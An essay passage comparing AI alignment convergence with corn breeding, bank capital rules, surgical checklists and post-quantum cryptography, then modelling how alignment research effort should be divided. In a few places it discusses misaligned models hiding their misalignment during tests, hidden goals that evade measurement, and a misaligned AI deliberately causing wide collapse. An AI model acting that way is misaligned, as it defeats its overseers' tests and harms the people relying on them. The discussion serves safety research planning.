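There were earlier warnings too. According to Bruns, scientists discovered the new strain in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt. Plant scientists in Wisconsin, who were studying a different disease called yellow leaf blight, noticed that female plants in their breeding fields were badly diseased while the male plants beside them were hardly affected. As the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2025) recounts, they then planted pairs of lines that were genetically identical except for the trait. Only the lines with the trait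 were susceptible, which pointed to the trait itself as the problem.

Seed companies went back to lines that needed detasselling by hand. These hybrids performed worse than the earlier ones, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, but they resisted the disease, and the epidemic lasted only one year. The industry recovered quickly because breeders still had seed without the trait and knew how to use it.

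The comparison with attackers is fairly close. A fungus that can exploit a common trait can infect most of a country's fields, just as a jailbreak is more valuable if it works on most models. But the harm from the blight was roughly proportional to the number of diseased plants, and the country could live on the remaining 84% of its corn. A simple field trial could also expose the corn's weakness, whereas a misaligned model might hide its misalignment by behaving well during the trial.

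### Common rules for banks

Corn became uniform because uniformity was cheap, whereas bank regulators pursued it deliberately. The first Basel accord, a 1988 agreement on how much capital international banks must hold, begins by describing its aim as "international convergence of supervisory regulations" (Global Network for Advanced Management, *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, 2015). Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Part of the case for common rules was that they would raise minimum standards and prevent banks from moving their business to countries with weaker regulation, a practice that Booth, in *The Systemic Risk of International Financial Regulation*, calls regulatory arbitrage.

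The accord required capital equal to 8% of a bank's assets, but it counted safer-looking assets at part of their value. An ordinary business loan counted in full and a home mortgage at half. From 2001, American rules counted the highest-rated securities made from bundles of mortgages at a fifth. A bank with $8 million of capital could therefore hold $100 million of business loans, $200 million of mortgages or $500 million of these securities. Every bank under these rules had the same reason to prefer the securities, and if regulators had underestimated the risk, the mistake affected all the banks at once.

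Many banks also used similar risk models. Value-at-risk, the usual measure, estimates a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, such as in 1% of ten-day periods, and banks often calculated it from a few years of recent prices. After a calm period, the estimates were low at every bank, which encouraged all of them to take more risk. When prices fell, the estimates rose everywhere and gave the banks a reason to sell the same assets at once, which pushed prices down further.

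Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in *Rethinking the financial network* that complexity and homogeneity had made the financial system both robust and fragile. It could absorb ordinary shocks, but under stress banks hoarded money and rushed to sell assets, which made the damage worse. In another speech, summarised by the Bank of England, he observed that banks' individual attempts to diversify had made the system as a whole less diverse.

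In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that harmonised rules encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies, so regulators' errors contributed to a global crisis. She would keep the Basel framework but let countries depart from its rules and experiment, with other regulators reviewing the departures.

The main reply is that banks had too little capital and too little supervision, and would have been in trouble under varied rules too. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) blamed excessive borrowing and widespread failures of regulation and supervision. It found that by 2007 the five largest American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital. At that level, a 2.5% fall in asset values would wipe out a bank's capital.

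The effect of similarity between banks depends on how much capital they hold. Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each asset has an independent 10% chance of losing a tenth of its value. A bank fails if its losses exceed its capital.

| What the banks hold | Capital as a share of assets | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 8% or 3% | 10% | 1% |
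| Both hold half of each asset | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Both hold half of each asset | 3% | 19% | 19% |

With 8% capital, a bank that holds both assets survives a fall in one of them, so becoming alike makes each bank safer without making joint failure more likely. With 3%, similarity is dangerous because the banks have too little capital to absorb the loss, and a fall in either asset brings down both.

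Canada's experience supports the emphasis on capital. Its banks followed the Basel rules too, but the regulator capped their total assets at about 20 times capital, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis. Romano's supporters could answer that this cap was a useful national addition to the common rules.

Banks also tend to become alike even when regulators don't push them to. *Appreciating diversity* cites three reasons from the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner: governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, a bank has no reason to count the risk its similarity creates for others, and bankers copy one another. Removing common rules would therefore not be enough to make banks different. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (2012), Goodhart and Wagner criticise the later Basel III rules for ignoring the lack of diversity across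 institutions. In *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation* (2009), Viral Acharya proposed making banks hold more capital if their risks are closely correlated with those of other banks.

The nearest equivalent of capital in AI safety is a safeguard that still works when the alignment technique fails, such as strict limits on what a model can access. As with the Basel rules, if a shared test underestimates one kind of risk, competition will lead companies towards that risk.

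Banks, however, fail partly because other banks fail. They lend to one another, and a forced sale by one reduces the value of what the others own. One developer's alignment failure does not weaken another developer's model unless the failed model attacks the other or the other is trained on the failed model's outputs. Central banks can also lend to a sound bank in a panic, but there is nothing similar for an AI system that has gone out of control.

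### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a shared procedure that leaves the operation itself to the surgeon. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

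The death rate fell more where it had been higher. It fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in lower-income settings and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four richer ones, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. This fits the case for convergence, since the weakest hospitals had the most to gain. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements may explain part of the change.

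Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and hospitals reported very high compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

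The range of uncertainty runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the earlier study but not a smaller, useful reduction. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain, because they started with a lower death rate than even the richer hospitals in the earlier study, although the mix of operations was different.

Another explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the items on the checklist. Lucian Leape, a leading figure in patient safety, argued this in an editorial published with the Ontario study. *Implementing a surgical checklist: More than checking a box* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) gives direct evidence of the problem from an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed complete compliance with the part of the checklist used before the first cut. But observers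 who watched 142 operations saw teams carry out only 4 of that part's 13 items on average, and no team carried out all of them.

Getting a surgical team to change how it works takes more effort than ordering it to fill in a form. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them adapt the surgical safety checklist, train their teams and monitor how they used it. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaths within 30 days of surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while at the state's other hospitals they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. The hospitals that finished the programme were probably more committed to safety than the rest, which may be the hardest thing to produce with a rule, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference.

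A law that requires AI developers to publish a safety framework could have the same result as Ontario's rule. The children's hospital would have passed an audit of its records. An auditor who watches staff run a test, or repeats it, will learn more than one who checks that a report exists.

AI developers also have much less evidence to learn from. The Ontario study covered about 1,500 deaths, which was still too few to show whether checklists save a modest number of lives. A developer releases a few major models a year, and nobody can wait for that many catastrophes to learn whether a procedure prevents them. Another difference is that a shared checklist is unlikely to cause failures at many hospitals at once. A skipped item endangers one patient, and a mistake in the list would usually show up in some hospitals before it did great harm everywhere.

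### Quantum-resistant cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network and verify digital signatures. It relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, the most common older methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on replacements since 2016 through an open competition. Teams submit designs, anyone may attack them, and NIST narrows the field over several rounds. Anthropic notes that researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences that the agency held on the work between 2018 and 2025.

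In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both, like the planned signature standard FN-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that all three share a particular kind of lattice structure, so one mathematical advance could affect them all.

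NIST anticipated this and also standardised a signature scheme that uses different mathematics, SPHINCS+ (now called SLH-DSA), which SecurityWeek describes as a backup for the lattice schemes. For key agreement, it chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes. HQC needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, but NIST wanted a backup based on "a different math approach". NIST accepted a less efficient method because it would probably fail for different reasons, and Dung and Mai reason the same way about alignment techniques.

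### HAWK and the disclosures of late 2026

NIST also invited further signature schemes in 2022, and nine of them reached the third round in May 2026. One was HAWK, a lattice scheme from Leiden University and partners at other institutions (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), HAWK was attractive because it was fast and had short signatures of 555 bytes. Mattsson had predicted in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026) that NIST would not standardise it, because two lattice signatures were enough.

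In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found a symmetry in the scheme's lattice that nobody had exploited, which halved the effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break.

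HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they withdrew it because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the size of the parameters, would have made HAWK uncompetitive. No product had to change, and the eight other candidates stayed in the competition. But four of those eight belong to a single family, oil and vinegar, so even a deliberately varied list can contain groups of closely related schemes.

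On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of these schemes would take much more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is far from practical. But the attack exploits the structure that makes the schemes efficient, and the panel expects it to improve. Anthropic found no such attack on less structured lattices, which are slower to use.

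Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to quantum-resistant methods because of separate discoveries about cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and that NIST's new standards do not share them. They have not named the affected methods. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. Latacora (2026), in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*, infers that the discoveries probably concern common elliptic curves.

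The events of 2026 weaken the argument for relying on a method's record. Two years of human review proved to be less reliable evidence than it had seemed once a more capable reviewer arrived. An alignment technique's record against today's testers may also prove less reliable when stronger models start looking for its flaws.

### Convergence with a hedge

Cryptographers converge on shared methods more than most engineers do. They discourage companies from inventing their own encryption, because amateur schemes usually contain mistakes that outsiders don't get a chance to find. Companies instead get a baseline of security from shared public standards that many researchers have tried to break. To protect against one standard failing, cryptographers choose standards from different mathematical families, and many systems use two at once.

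Suppose methods A and B each have a 5% chance of failing over some period, independently of each other. Organisations that need protection can all use A, split between the two, or all use a hybrid that an attacker can defeat only by breaking both.

| Choice | Some organisations lose protection | All lose protection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 5% | 5% |
| Half use A and half use B | 9.75% | 0.25% |
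| Everyone uses A and B together | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Dividing the organisations involves the same trade-off as using separate alignment techniques. The hybrid does at least as well on both sides of that trade-off, but it needs more computing and is more complex. CIRG recommends such hybrids, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another. It also recommends that NIST standardise more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency".

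The hedge is imperfect in practice. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses ML-KEM, typically combined with an older algorithm. The older algorithm is usually an elliptic-curve method. If Latacora's guess is right, both halves of the most common hybrid came into question in the same week, though for unrelated reasons and with no known practical attack on ML-KEM. Engineers had added the older algorithm mainly in case the new mathematics failed before quantum computers arrived, and had not expected ordinary computers to threaten the older algorithm so soon.

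HQC, the backup encryption algorithm, isn't ready either. NIST selected it in 2025 and planned to complete the standard by 2027, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST Selects HQC As Fifth Algorithm For Post-Quantum Encryption, Adding Backup Security*. The standard was still unfinished in early December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

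In the HAWK demonstration, Anthropic's program recovered a working key, used it to sign a message and checked the signature with NIST's own software. Anyone can repeat such a test, and the result is hard to dispute. Alignment has no equivalent, and a claim that a training method produces hidden goals is much harder to settle. Even in cryptography, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, because they could not run it from beginning to end.

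Hybrids are also hard to copy in alignment, except among the safeguards around a model. NIST's open competition is easier to copy. NIST lets outsiders attack a method before anyone depends on it, and it is a public agency with no product to sell, unlike the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they put into those attacks. Such reports would be just as useful for alignment techniques, since a method may have no known failures only because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

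### Discovery, replacement and spread

The four cases differ in how people found the flaw, how long a replacement took and whether one failure led to others.

| Case | How people find a flaw | How fast they can replace the method | Whether one failure spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Visible disease and side-by-side field trials | About a year, because older seed still existed | Yes, from field to field |
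| Banks | Losses, after risk models had shown little danger | Years of negotiation and gradual change | Yes, through loans, forced sales and panic |
| Surgical checklist | Comparisons of thousands of operations, or direct observation | Quickly on paper, slowly in the habits of a team | Hardly at all |
| Cryptography | Public attacks that others can repeat | A day for HAWK, years for methods in wide use | To every user of the method, and possibly to related methods |

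Some alignment failures are easy to find in the way HAWK's was. Another team can try a jailbreak and see whether it works. Hidden goals are more like the risks that banks built up before 2008, because the usual measurements may look reassuring until the damage starts. For such failures, agreement among developers who all use the same measurements is weak evidence of safety.

Replacing a method can take longer than it seems. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update quickly because it went back to an earlier model from much the same training process. If the process itself turned out to be unsafe, developers would need a different method that already worked, comparable to the old corn seed. Even though replacements mostly exist for quantum-resistant cryptography, the federal deadline for adopting it is 2030, moved up from 2035. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*,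 Otto (2026) reports that the NSA stressed the ability to replace a method as much as the method's strength.

Replacing a flawed method also doesn't undo all of its damage. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to read later, and better encryption won't protect messages they have already copied. Similarly, developers can't apply a better alignment technique to copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

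Failures could spread among AI systems faster than in any of these fields. A jailbreak that works on several models can reach users around the world within hours of being published, whereas the corn fungus took a season to cross the country. A misaligned AI system might also cause a wider collapse intentionally, unlike the fungus or the banks.

Common procedures like the checklist are therefore the safest thing to copy. If a rule about reporting incidents is badly designed, people can usually notice and change it before it does much harm. A shared training method is riskier because its flaws may stay hidden until it is too late to develop an alternative. Corn breeders had kept their alternative by luck and habit. NIST deliberately chose a backup but hadn't finished it when the first doubts about lattices arose. This suggests that developers who want a reserve alignment method need to start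 work on it years before they expect to use it.

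## How to divide research effort, and how it is divided now

Which alignment methods developers will have in reserve depends on how the field divides people and money among rival approaches (its research portfolio).

A research field may need only one approach to work, so a division of effort should be judged by the chance that at least one approach succeeds. Spreading researchers more widely can raise or lower that chance. The usual argument for a broad portfolio comes from finance, where investors avoid putting all their money into one company. The comparison fits poorly because an investor's return is an average over everything they hold. Spreading the money makes that average steadier, and most investors will give up a little expected profit for the steadiness. An investor with nine worthless holdings out of ten has usually lost most of the money, whereas a field with nine failed approaches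 still succeeds if the tenth solves the problem.

### Searching for one method or combining several

Researchers may pursue several alignment methods because they expect one to work but don't know which, or because they expect each to solve only part of the problem and plan to combine them. Nardo (2022), in *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, observed that alignment researchers favour diversity mostly for the first reason, and proposed taking combinations more seriously.

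Nardo planned to write each method as a separate piece of software with defined inputs and outputs. People could then combine the pieces and replace any that broke, as cryptographers do with their basic algorithms. One combination would confine an AI to a narrow text channel, make it choose at random among its top 1% of actions, penalise large effects on the world and let people inspect a simplified version of its network. Nardo suspected that this would be safer than any of the four methods alone, but did not know whether it would offer a better trade-off between safety and ability.

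The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Nardo that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases, for roughly the same reasons. Suppose three methods each catch half of all dangerous actions. If they miss actions independently, only 12.5% get past all three. But if 40% of dangerous actions are too hard for any of the methods, and the misses are independent only among the rest, about 40% get past all three, which is not much better than the 50% that get past one.

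Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, compared the plan to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. Layers of protection can keep accidents from disrupting a system that already works, but a misaligned AI has no good behaviour to protect.

Whether AI safety requires one successful alignment method or a combination of several affects how the field should spend its money. If one is enough, a second success adds little. If safety requires a combination, later successes remain valuable, and somebody also has to test how the methods work together. Specialists in a single method have little reason to run those tests.

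### How quickly returns diminish

A simple model shows when it helps to divide researchers between approaches. Approach A has a 50% chance of being viable, meaning that enough work on it would solve the problem. Approach B has an independent 20% chance. If an approach is viable, x researchers working on it will solve the problem with probability 1 − exp(−x/k). That probability is 63% with k researchers and 95% with 3k, so a smaller k means that fewer researchers are needed.

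With 100 researchers, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is:

| Researchers on A / on B | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 49% | 32% |
| 75 / 25 | 54% | 30% |
| 50 / 50 | 53% | 26% |

When k is 25, 75 people would almost certainly solve A if it can be solved, so the last 25 add less than 2 percentage points to the chance of success and are more useful on B. When k is 100, A is still short of people, and moving a quarter of them to B loses more on A than it gains on B.

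In this model, it becomes worth moving somebody to B once the number of people on A exceeds

k × ln(odds of A / odds of B)

The odds are 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 4 for B, so the threshold is about 1.4k, or 35 people when k is 25 and 139 when k is 100. Researchers beyond the threshold should be divided equally between A and B. With 100 researchers and a k of 25, that puts about 67 on A and 33 on B. The exact split matters much less than having a reasonable number of people on each, since both mixed splits in the table come within about a percentage point of the best result.

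Nobody knows k for any real alignment approach. The formula also assumes that the first person on an approach is the most productive, which is doubtful because someone working alone has no shared tools and no colleagues to check the work. If the first 20 people on each approach do only groundwork, the result for k = 25 reverses, with 48% for putting everyone on A and 46% for the 75/25 split. Someone who is excellent at one kind of research may also be mediocre at another, so moving people between approaches would lose more output than the model implies.

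### Approaches that share an assumption

The example also assumed that A and B succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that both can work only if future AI resembles today's language models, that there is a 60% chance it will, and that the overall chances for A and B are still 50% and 20%. With k = 25, the 75/25 split now gives a 50% chance of success, hardly better than the 49% from A alone. Adding researchers could not raise that chance above 60%.

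The 25 people would do slightly more good as a hedge if they worked on a third approach that did not need the assumption, even if it looked half as promising, with only a 10% chance of being viable. The total would then be 51%.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, made the same case without the arithmetic, arguing that a line of research is worth having if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna compared research groups by how closely they expected future AI to resemble current systems, how abstractly they treated problems, whether they defined goals directly or had the system learn them from data, and whether they pictured AI as one agent or as many separate parts. On this view, the controversial mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was valuable because no other group combined the same assumptions. Krakovna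 thought too few people were studying modular systems and less popular learning algorithms.

Early AI safety research shows how a narrow set of assumptions can delay progress. Much of it concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning, and comparatively few safety researchers worked on the other kinds of deep learning that later produced large language models. If researchers had spread their efforts more widely, the field would have started work on these models earlier.

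AE Studio, a software consultancy that took up alignment research, makes a bolder argument for neglected ideas. If there are 100 unexplored approaches and each has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it exceeds 99%. AE Studio's own candidates include imitating the brain mechanisms behind empathy and training AI on signals from people's brains.

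AE Studio describes its model as highly simplified. Most importantly, it leaves out effort. If 100 researchers took one approach each and k were 25, the chance that anyone succeeded would be about 4%. The assumption that ideas succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. If all the ideas relied on one assumption with an even chance of being true, the chance that at least one worked could never exceed 50%, however many there were.

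Long shots make more sense once a field is large. By the formula above, an approach with a 1% chance should get its first researcher when about 115 people are working on A if k is 25, or about 460 if k is 100.

### Why anyone would choose the less promising approach

Even when a community would benefit from having some people work on B, no individual has an obvious reason to do so. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If all scientists see the same evidence and each chooses the method most likely to succeed, they all choose the same one. Kitcher argued that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit will consider how many colleagues would share it, and may prefer a method with worse odds that fewer people are working on.

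In the example with k = 25, researchers who chose the more promising approach would all work on A, and the chance of success would be 49%. If the members of a successful team shared a prize equally, A would lose its advantage once about 83 people were working on it, and the other 17 would do as well on B. That split raises the chance of success to 53%, close to the best possible.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes only a week later. He showed that this rule is well suited to dividing effort efficiently when a second success brings society little extra benefit.

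That condition fits a search for one method, but it fits badly if safety depends on combining partial methods. In that case, the fourth layer of protection may be as valuable as the first, and rewarding only those who discover a method first would discourage the people who refine and test methods. Alignment also has an incentive problem that Kitcher and Strevens did not consider. Companies employ many alignment researchers to improve products they are about to sell. A reserve method that is never needed may bring its inventors neither recognition nor pay, even if developing it was a sensible precaution.

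### When a field should converge

At some point a field has to stop exploring and use what it has learned. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) studies this transition by simulating scientists who repeatedly choose between methods whose success rates they don't know. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks best, then updates their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky early ones can make the whole group permanently abandon the better method, much as in Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exploration. Groups with fewer connections take longer to agree but settle on the better method more often.

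Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right.

In this model, diversity helps only if it eventually ends. Scientists who start with strong opinions also keep rival methods in use. But a group that is both opinionated and poorly connected can keep disagreeing for a very long time, with many members still using the worse method.

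In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's earlier model and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning there were few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. For easier problems, well-connected groups were about as accurate as less connected ones and agreed sooner.

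Parts of alignment are probably among the hard problems. For example, a test for hidden goals produces weak evidence, and few groups can run one on a leading model. Even so, the simulations are a poor reason to keep results secret, because secrecy also makes mistakes slower to correct. Funders can preserve diversity more directly by paying one or two groups to keep working on an approach after others abandon it.

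The models suggest that a field should converge when more evidence is unlikely to change its choice, or when waiting would do more harm than choosing wrongly. Defences against known jailbreaks, which are easy to test, come close to meeting the first condition, but methods for preventing deception do not. A research programme that needs ten years is no use if very capable AI arrives in three. But because nobody knows when it will arrive, it makes sense to keep some slow programmes going alongside the fast ones.

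### Where researchers work now

The most detailed recent survey of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), which covers about 70 research agendas in the year to November 2025. For most of them, Arb estimates the number of full-time staff or the equivalent in part-time work:

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving models by adjusting their outputs, as in the standard training pipeline | more than 500 "in some sense" |
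| Reverse engineering how models work inside | 100–200 |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards during use | 100 or more |
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacking models to find flaws | 100 or more |
| Steering a model's internal activity | 20–100 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control: getting useful work from models that may be misaligned | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
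| Scientist AI | 1–10 |

These figures are rough guesses. Arb spent about two hours on each agenda and used only public information. An early version listed some of AE Studio's papers under invented titles, which Arb corrected after a complaint. The figures can't be added up, because one person can appear under several agendas. Counting only staff at organisations known for AI safety work gives about 600 people for the whole technical field in 2025. Arb's figures are larger, probably because they include the teams that do ordinary fine-tuning at AI companies.

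The gap between the top and bottom of the table would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. If Arb had overestimated work on the standard pipeline fivefold and underestimated work on Scientist AI fivefold, the pipeline would still have at least twice as many people working on it. The review has no separate entry for iterated amplification.

Companies do much of the work at the top of the table, but safety is a small part of what they do. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at all five large Western developers that Arb Research compares, and less than 1% at the one with the smallest share.

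Agendas are also unevenly divided among the problems they address. The project's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 agendas that could help specify human values, but only 6 that could help keep an advanced system willing to accept correction or shutdown.

Publication counts show a similar pattern among the companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides credit for each paper on generative AI among its authors' institutions. From January 2020 to March 2025, companies produced the equivalent of 255 papers on safety and reliability, and academic institutions produced 438. These papers made up 20% of the companies' output and 14% of the academic institutions'. But the companies concentrated on testing and alignment, and published little on governance, AI agents or risks that appear after release.

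AI safety research has grown rapidly, but attention is still uneven across topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it covers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Research on racial harm did not grow with the field. At the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety and ethics focused on race.

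### What experts would prioritise

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high importance score meant that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings. The top area, predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, or 21.25 out of 25 for promise. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

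The ranking is based on few responses. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and they mostly rated areas they knew well. The five highest-ranked areas had between three and nine ratings each, so one more respondent could have changed the order. The two-year horizon also puts theory and other slow work at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas that respondents considered highly important but too large for $10 million, including some attempts to understand how models reason.

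A deeper problem with using such a ranking to build a portfolio is that it scores each area separately, so two areas that depend on the same doubtful assumption can both come near the top. A funder who worked down the list might end up with several projects that would all fail if that assumption were wrong. Evaluation is a partial exception, because a good test is useful whichever approach turns out to work best, and it gives the field better evidence about when to converge.

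People who lead organisations gave a different answer to a broader question. In February 2026, 58 attendees of a meeting on existential risk were given a list of 14 fields and each chose up to three that most needed extra resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy were near the top. The organisers had invited people worried about these risks, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would prefer. They also don't show which technical approaches should grow.

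International agreement on priorities doesn't settle that either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers risk assessment and the specification, design and verification of trustworthy systems. Almost any agenda in Arb's review could fit within that scope.

### Where the money comes from

No good public total exists for spending on each approach. Arb Research does not try to compile one, but it does name funders. Industry pays for nearly all the work on adjusting models' outputs and for most safeguards. Arb lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for Arb's review, as a funder of more than 20 of the roughly 70 agendas. In 2025 Coefficient Giving offered $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, an average of about $1.9 million per area.

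Governments fund some research agendas that companies neglect. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on Scientist AI, mathematical guarantees of safety, and theories of how agents learn. UK AISI funds research on several kinds of test and on proofs that a safety procedure would work given enough resources.

Small agendas can lack researchers as well as money. Scientist AI has at least six funders, including the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, yet Arb estimated that no more than ten people were working on it. Attendees at the February 2026 meeting broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talented people than of money. A grant may therefore achieve little unless it pays for training or attracts experienced researchers from other work.

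### Too concentrated or too scattered?

According to Dung and Mai, the inexpensive techniques in the standard pipeline fail under many of the same conditions. Far more people work on these techniques than on any others. The work also depends on many shared assumptions. Arb Research lists more than ten, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that it will be hard for models to deceive people on their first attempt, and that dangerous abilities will be harder to achieve than alignment. If one of the important assumptions is false, much of the work could lose its value at once.

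The concentration may also reinforce itself. O'Brien and colleagues warn that newcomers and funders without better guidance may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out less publicised work. Because one foundation funds so many agendas, many of them could lose support together if its staff misjudge a whole type of research, even if the agendas rest on different ideas.

The best argument for the present concentration is that companies will use what these researchers produce. Returns also don't seem to have run out, since in 2026 Kutasov and colleagues were still finding changes to ordinary safety training that cut failure rates several-fold. In the model, k for the standard pipeline may be large, in which case adding more people to it would still be useful.

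Others could reasonably complain that the field is too scattered. Arb estimates that 18 agendas each have ten or fewer people working on them. Such small groups struggle to check their own results, build tools or train successors, and a single departure can end the work. If Wentworth is right that most ideas fail on the same hard cases, dozens of small projects may offer much less variety than we would expect from their number. The median estimate at the February 2026 meeting was a 50% chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. On that schedule, a team of three would also have little time to turn an idea into a method companies can use.

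Both complaints are partly right. The field has one very large group of related approaches and many very small groups, so it would probably gain more from expanding a few of the small groups than from starting new ones.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can try to interpret. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Arb estimated that 50 to 100 people were still working on this family of methods and listed 44 papers and posts. Zollman's work gives a reason for some of these people to continue, since one discouraging set of results can be misleading, but much less reason for all of them to continue.

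### Which changes make sense

The case for change is strongest for public and philanthropic money, because companies will pay for the standard pipeline anyway. In the example with k = 25, suppose companies employ 75 of the 100 researchers and put them all on A. The best overall split is about two-thirds on A. The chance of success would be 52% if outside funders divided the other 25 researchers in that proportion, and 54% if they put all 25 on B. Outside funders should therefore fund what the whole field lacks rather than balance their own portfolios.

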